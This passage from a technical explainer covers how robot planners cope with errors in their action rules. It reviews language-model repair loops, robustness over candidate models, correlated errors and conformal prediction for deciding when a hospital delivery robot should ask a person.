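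| Model | Base model | Trained | Trained, with loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 / 52.9 | 80.1 / 82.5 | 80.7 / 82.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8 / 61.5 | 77.2 / 81.2 | 78.9 / 80.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4 / 34.1 | 54.6 / 55.2 | 58.3 / 57.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5 / 39.9 | 29.7 / 29.2 | 37.6 / 31.5 |

For the first three models, nearly all the improvement came from training. The loop's effect is clearest in GPT-OSS, which got worse with training. The loop returned the share of problems the model solved to its level before training, but recovered only about a fifth of the lost overlap with the correct facts.

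This loop could turn a harmless failure at the hospital into a harmful one. If the language model leaves out `(open corridor)` on a day when every door is closed, the planner finds no route and the medicine stays in the refrigerator. The loop then reports that the robot can't reach Ward B, and the model can respond by adding either `(open corridor)` or `(open door-4)`. Either line gives the planner a route, so the loop stops, but the second sends the robot to a closed door.

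Tests written by somebody else make a repair more trustworthy. The experiment by Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher included plans that had to work under the repaired rules and plans that had to fail at a particular step. For the carrying rule, a plan that turns the cooler on first should work, and one that leaves it off should fail.

The language models were compared with a symbolic method that ignores the meaning of names and searches for the smallest set of changes that passes every test. If switching on the cooler also lights a lamp, adding either `(cooler-on)` or `(lamp-on)` to the carrying rule would pass both tests, and the symbolic method would choose between them arbitrarily. A language model would probably recognise that the medicine needs the cooler.

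| Method | F1 | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic method | 0.49 | 100% |
| GLM 5.2, without seeing the tests | 0.87 | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with the tests in its prompt | 0.82 | 92% |

The symbolic method passes every test by design. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher conclude that the language models can't replace it, because a valid repair must pass every test. But the averages don't show how concentrated the failures were. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 92% over 12 domains but passed only 6% of the tests in one of them, Thoughtful, so it must have passed almost every test in the other 11. A program can run the tests, so a developer would know that the Thoughtful repair had failed and could reject it.

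The researchers suggest combining a language model, which ranks the possible changes, with a symbolic method, which makes sure the result passes every test, but they haven't built this yet. It would suit the carrying rule well, provided somebody who knows about the medicine writes the tests. If no test includes a plan with the cooler off, the faulty rule already passes.

The level of detail in the feedback also matters. In a block-stacking scene, Dai and colleagues' full system succeeded in 75% of runs, averaged over three language models. The rate fell to 52% when the feedback reported only that an error had occurred, and to 40% when a failure in the control tool ended the run. Removing the check of the plan against the requirements made little difference in this scene (77%), perhaps because the control tool caught the same contradictions later.

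A developer can use a repair loop and still guard against bad repairs by keeping one check outside the loop. In the hospital, the planner's error message can go back to the language model, but a door sensor should confirm any new `open` line before the robot leaves. The sensor check then catches a false line that the planner would accept.

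## How can a planner allow for errors in its own model?

A planner normally treats every statement in its domain model as true. A developer can instead mark the statements that might be wrong and have the planner look for a plan that works whether or not they are correct. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) presents a method for doing this with action rules.

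In their notation, an action can have possible preconditions and effects as well as certain ones. An engineer who suspects that the medicine needs cooling, but isn't sure, could write the carrying rule like this:

```
:precondition (and (robot-at ?from) (at ?m ?from)
                   (joins ?way ?from ?to) (open ?way))
:possible_precondition (and (cooler-on))
```

Each mark also has a probability of being real, which is one half if nobody supplies a figure. Every way of settling the marks gives one complete set of rules, called a candidate model, so K marks give 2ᴷ candidates. A plan's robustness is the total probability of the candidates under which it reaches the goal:

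R(plan) = Σ Pr(Dᵢ), over every candidate Dᵢ in which the plan works.

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that the medicine needs cooling. The plan that leaves the cooler off works only in the candidate model where cooling is unnecessary, so its robustness is 0.7. The plan that switches it on works in both candidates, so its robustness is 1. A planner that must reach a robustness of 0.9 will switch the cooler on, even though the engineer thinks cooling is probably unnecessary.

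This method only helps with errors that somebody suspects, because it assumes that the true rules are among the candidates and that anything left unmarked doesn't affect the action. If nobody thinks to mark cooling, the plan with the cooler off gets a robustness of 1.

A plan's robustness also depends on what happens after an action fails. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a plan with two actions. The first will achieve the goal if it runs, but it may need a condition that doesn't hold. The second can always run, but it may not achieve the goal. If each problem has a 50% chance of occurring, the plan's robustness is 0.75, because the plan fails only when both occur. If the chance that the first action needs the missing condition rises to 90%, robustness falls to 0.55.

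Those figures apply if a failed action changes nothing and the robot carries on with the plan. If one failed action ended the plan, they would be 0.5 and 0.1. Carrying on is reasonable for a robot that tries a locked door, but a second delivery attempt won't help if the medicine has already warmed up.

### The cost of considering every candidate

Just twenty marks give more than a million candidates. In a later version of the paper, Nguyen and colleagues proved that calculating robustness is #P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest counting problems and at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. An exact method that is fast on every large problem is therefore very unlikely to exist.

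Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, first turned each doubt about the model into a hidden fact about the starting state, such as "carrying requires the cooler", which is fixed but unknown. An existing planner for uncertain starting states then searched for a plan. This took between four and nine minutes on a logistics problem with five doubts, and so only 32 candidate models. They concluded that the translation suits only small problems, and presented a heuristic search called PISA that handles much larger ones.

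*Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) presents DeFault, a planner that takes a shortcut by recording what would make each step fail. It can then count either the failing candidates or the diagnoses, which are the smallest combinations of marks that would make the plan fail. In the paper's worked example, a three-step plan with five marks fails in 26 of 32 candidates. Three diagnoses, two with a single mark and one with a pair, cover all 26.

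Tests on four kinds of problem, including chemical pathways and printer routes, compared DeFault with an optimistic version that ignored the marks. Counting only single-mark diagnoses, DeFault found the more robust plan 629 times, and the optimistic version 155 times. But DeFault solved only 1,075 problems within the time limit, while the optimistic version solved 1,751.

Weber and Bryce also built an agent that learns by acting about the possible preconditions marked in its model. If an action succeeds while a possible precondition is false, the agent concludes that the precondition isn't real. The agent generally had fewer failures and replanned less often with DeFault's plans. In the hospital, though, the robot would wrongly conclude that `(cooler-on)` isn't a real precondition, because a trip with the cooler off looks like a success.

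### When guesses share a source

Researchers usually calculate a candidate's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its marks, which assumes that the marks are independent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that marks may be correlated and that a Bayesian network could represent this, but they assume independence because describing the correlations would require much more knowledge from whoever writes the rules.

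That assumption can make a planner choose the worse plan. Suppose the robot can reach a laboratory by two routes. Route A passes through three doors, all of which one model listed as open after reading notices with the same template. Route B passes through two doors, one listed as open from a notice and the other from a photograph. Each listing has a 90% chance of being right.

If all the listings are independent, A works with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 and B with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so the planner picks B. But if the template misleads the model about either all three doors or none, A works with probability 0.9 and is the better route.

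A can be better even if its listings share only some of their failures. Let the beta factor, β, be the fraction of each listing's failures that come from the shared template. A then works with probability 0.729/(1 − 0.1β)², which exceeds 0.81, making A better, when β is above about 0.51.

The order reverses the other way when the doors are alternatives and the robot needs only one of them to be open:

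| | All listings independent | A's listings stand or fall together |
|---|---|---|
| A, needs all three doors | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| B, needs both doors | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A, needs any one of three | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| B, needs either of two | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The logistics test by Nguyen and colleagues contains both situations. Robots in two cities have to load heavy containers onto trucks, and each city has one robot from each manufacturer. Either all of a manufacturer's robots can lift the containers or none can, and the chance that none can is 0.7. Trying the same robot again is useless, but adding robots from other manufacturers helps. With k manufacturers, the chance of success is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 30% for one, 51% for two and 83% for five.

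The plan has to succeed in both cities, however, so it should use the same manufacturers in each. It works with probability 0.3 if one manufacturer's robots do the loading in both cities, but with probability 0.3², or 0.09, if each city uses a different manufacturer. The planner got this right because the researchers had written one mark per manufacturer instead of one per robot.

The definition of robustness requires only a probability for each candidate model, so errors don't have to be independent. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a planner that works from a weighted set of whole candidate models. A developer could give such a planner two versions of the hospital's notices that share a template, with a weight of 0.9 on "all correct" and 0.1 on "all wrong". The weights are difficult to know and would have to come from records of which mistakes occur together.

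### Candidates written by a language model

The candidates can also come from a language model instead of a person's doubts. In *Planning in the Dark*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2025) had several instances of GLM, an open language model, each write a version of the same action rules, using a high temperature so the versions would vary. They wanted to avoid needing an expert, because in another group's earlier work an expert needed 59 rounds of correction for one domain.

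The system combines rules from different instances, so ten instances that each write one rule for each of five actions give up to 100,000 complete sets. A second neural network then compares each rule with the English description of its action and scores their similarity. The system drops rules with low scores. A planner tries the remaining sets, and the system ranks the resulting plans by the total similarity score of their rules.

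With ten instances, the filter cut the number of sets from 31,483 to 1,051. The share that a planner could solve rose from 10.9% to 23.0%, but the filter also discarded 93% of the solvable sets, reducing them from 3,419 to 242.

Four PDDL experts then ranked plans without knowing their sources. On a scale where 1 is best, plans from the reference rules averaged 1.79, the new system's plans 2.97 and plans written directly by a language model 3.62. In a dungeon game, the experts preferred the directly written plans, which included picking up a sword. The rules didn't require a sword for that problem, so the planner had left that step out, just as the hospital's planner leaves the cooler off.

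Huang and colleagues claim only that the plans are sound relative to the rules. Choosing sets of rules that let a planner find a plan may favour some mistakes, because a rule with a missing precondition is easier to satisfy than the correct rule.

More instances help if their mistakes differ. In an appendix to the 2024 preprint, Huang and colleagues estimate that ten instances have a 95.2% chance of producing at least one solvable set of five rules if each rule is usable with probability 0.05. But the calculation uses 5¹⁰ sets instead of 10⁵, and correcting that gives about 3%. That figure is still too high because it treats the sets as independent, although they reuse the same 50 rules. A solvable set exists only if every action gets at least one usable rule, which has probability (1 − 0.95¹⁰)⁵, or about 1%. The system worked in the experiments because GLM's rules were far better than those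 assumed in the appendix.

Mixing rules can't correct a mistake that all ten instances make. If every instance omits `(cooler-on)` because the hospital's instructions don't mention cooling, all 100,000 sets contain the same faulty carrying rule. The filter can't detect the omission either, because it compares the rule with those same instructions. The system would return many plans, all with the cooler off, and their number would give a false impression of variety.

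If only one instance in ten included the condition, the hospital could still benefit by planning for robustness instead of ranking the sets. A plan that switches the cooler on works under all ten versions of the rule, while a plan that leaves it off works under nine. The most robust plan therefore switches the cooler on, even though a majority vote among the instances would drop the condition.

### Knowing when to ask

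The filter in *Planning in the Dark* gets its threshold from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses cases with known answers to decide which options to keep. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) had already used the method in a system called KnowNo to decide when a robot should ask a person. If someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, one of them metal, the robot should ask which bowl the person means.

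KnowNo has a language model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each. If conformal prediction narrows the options to one, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the robot shows the remaining options to a person.

The hospital could do this with its notices. Staff check 99 doors and record the probability the model gave the right answer for each notice. The score for a notice is 1 minus that probability, so a higher score means a worse prediction. To keep the right answer 95% of the time, the hospital sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 95th. In general, for N cases and a permitted error rate ε, it takes the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉.

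Suppose that score is 0.7. For each new notice, the system keeps every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives 0.9 to "open" and 0.1 to "closed", only "open" remains and the robot relies on it. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4, both remain and the robot asks a porter.

If the new notice comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the scores are sorted. There is a 95% chance that it falls in the lowest 95, which keeps the right answer in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but the robot asks more often when they are poor.

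The guaranteed success rate is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set could give a lower one. Ren and colleagues therefore used 400 scenarios and a stricter threshold, so that the guaranteed rate holds with 99% probability for the set they drew. They also assume that the person who helps always answers correctly. In their experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

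### Where the guarantee stops

Calibration gives assurance only about new cases that resemble the calibration cases. If maintenance staff adopt a new template next month, the 99 old notices give no assurance about notices that use it. *Planning in the Dark* meets this condition only loosely, because it calibrated its filter on public planning domains and then used the filter on three unfamiliar ones.

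The guarantee permits shared errors even if the notices don't change. Suppose 4% of notices read "works complete, awaiting inspection", and the model gives 99% to "open" for all of them, although the doors are closed. If it reads all the others well, the 95% guarantee holds. The robot never asks about the misleading notices, and on a day when all ten doors have one, its list is wrong about every door. To promise 99%, the hospital would have to keep any answer with a probability of at least 1%, and the robot would also ask about many easy notices.

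The guarantee also applies to a notice chosen at random, but a planner chooses doors because they are listed as open. The earlier calculation showed that a 5% error rate per notice can spoil 40% of plans on a day when every door is closed.

Ren and colleagues solve a similar problem for plans with several steps. Each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps aren't independent, and the researchers calibrate on whole sequences instead. They score each sequence by the step at which the model gave the right answer the lowest probability. The hospital could do the same with whole days, scoring each day by the notice the model read worst. Then on at least 95% of days, the true state of every door would be among the answers kept. This guarantee would hold even if misreadings on the same day were related, provided that future days resemble the calibration days. However, each day counts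 as only one case, so collecting 99 cases would take more than three months.

### Is the fact worth checking?

KnowNo asks when the model is unsure, whatever a mistake would cost. A system can also take that cost into account. The value of checking a fact before acting is

value = (probability that the fact is wrong × loss avoided) − cost of checking.

Suppose door 4 is on the list, and finding it closed would waste 10 minutes. Calling a porter takes 1 minute and always gives the right answer. If the listing has a 5% chance of being wrong, the call saves an average of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 minutes but takes 1 minute. That is a net loss of 0.5 minutes, so the robot should go without calling.

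But 5% is the error rate for all notices, and the robot is deciding about a door that the model has listed as open. In the earlier example, where each door was open one day in ten, about 32% of the doors listed as open were closed. The call is therefore worth 0.32 × 10 − 1, or 2.2 minutes, so the robot should check. Xia and colleagues warn about this kind of mismatch, where one component produces a measure of confidence and another interprets it under different assumptions.

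A check is worth less if it can repeat the mistake. If a second reader misses 34% of the first reader's errors, as in the earlier mix of easy and confusing notices, it avoids only 66% of the loss. The check's value then falls to about 1.1 minutes, before counting any open doors it wrongly reports as closed.

Shared errors can also make a check more valuable. Suppose ten deliveries each depend on a different notice with a 5% chance of error. If the errors are independent, each call loses 0.5 minutes on average, so none is worth making. If one template makes all ten notices wrong together, a single call reveals the problem for every delivery and saves an average of 0.05 × 100 − 1, or 4 minutes.

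The same reasoning favours having a pharmacist review the carrying rule. Weber and Bryce left the problem of choosing which questions to ask an expert for future work, but their diagnoses suggest where to start. It is usually better to ask about a mark that can ruin the plan by itself than about one that does harm only in combination with others.
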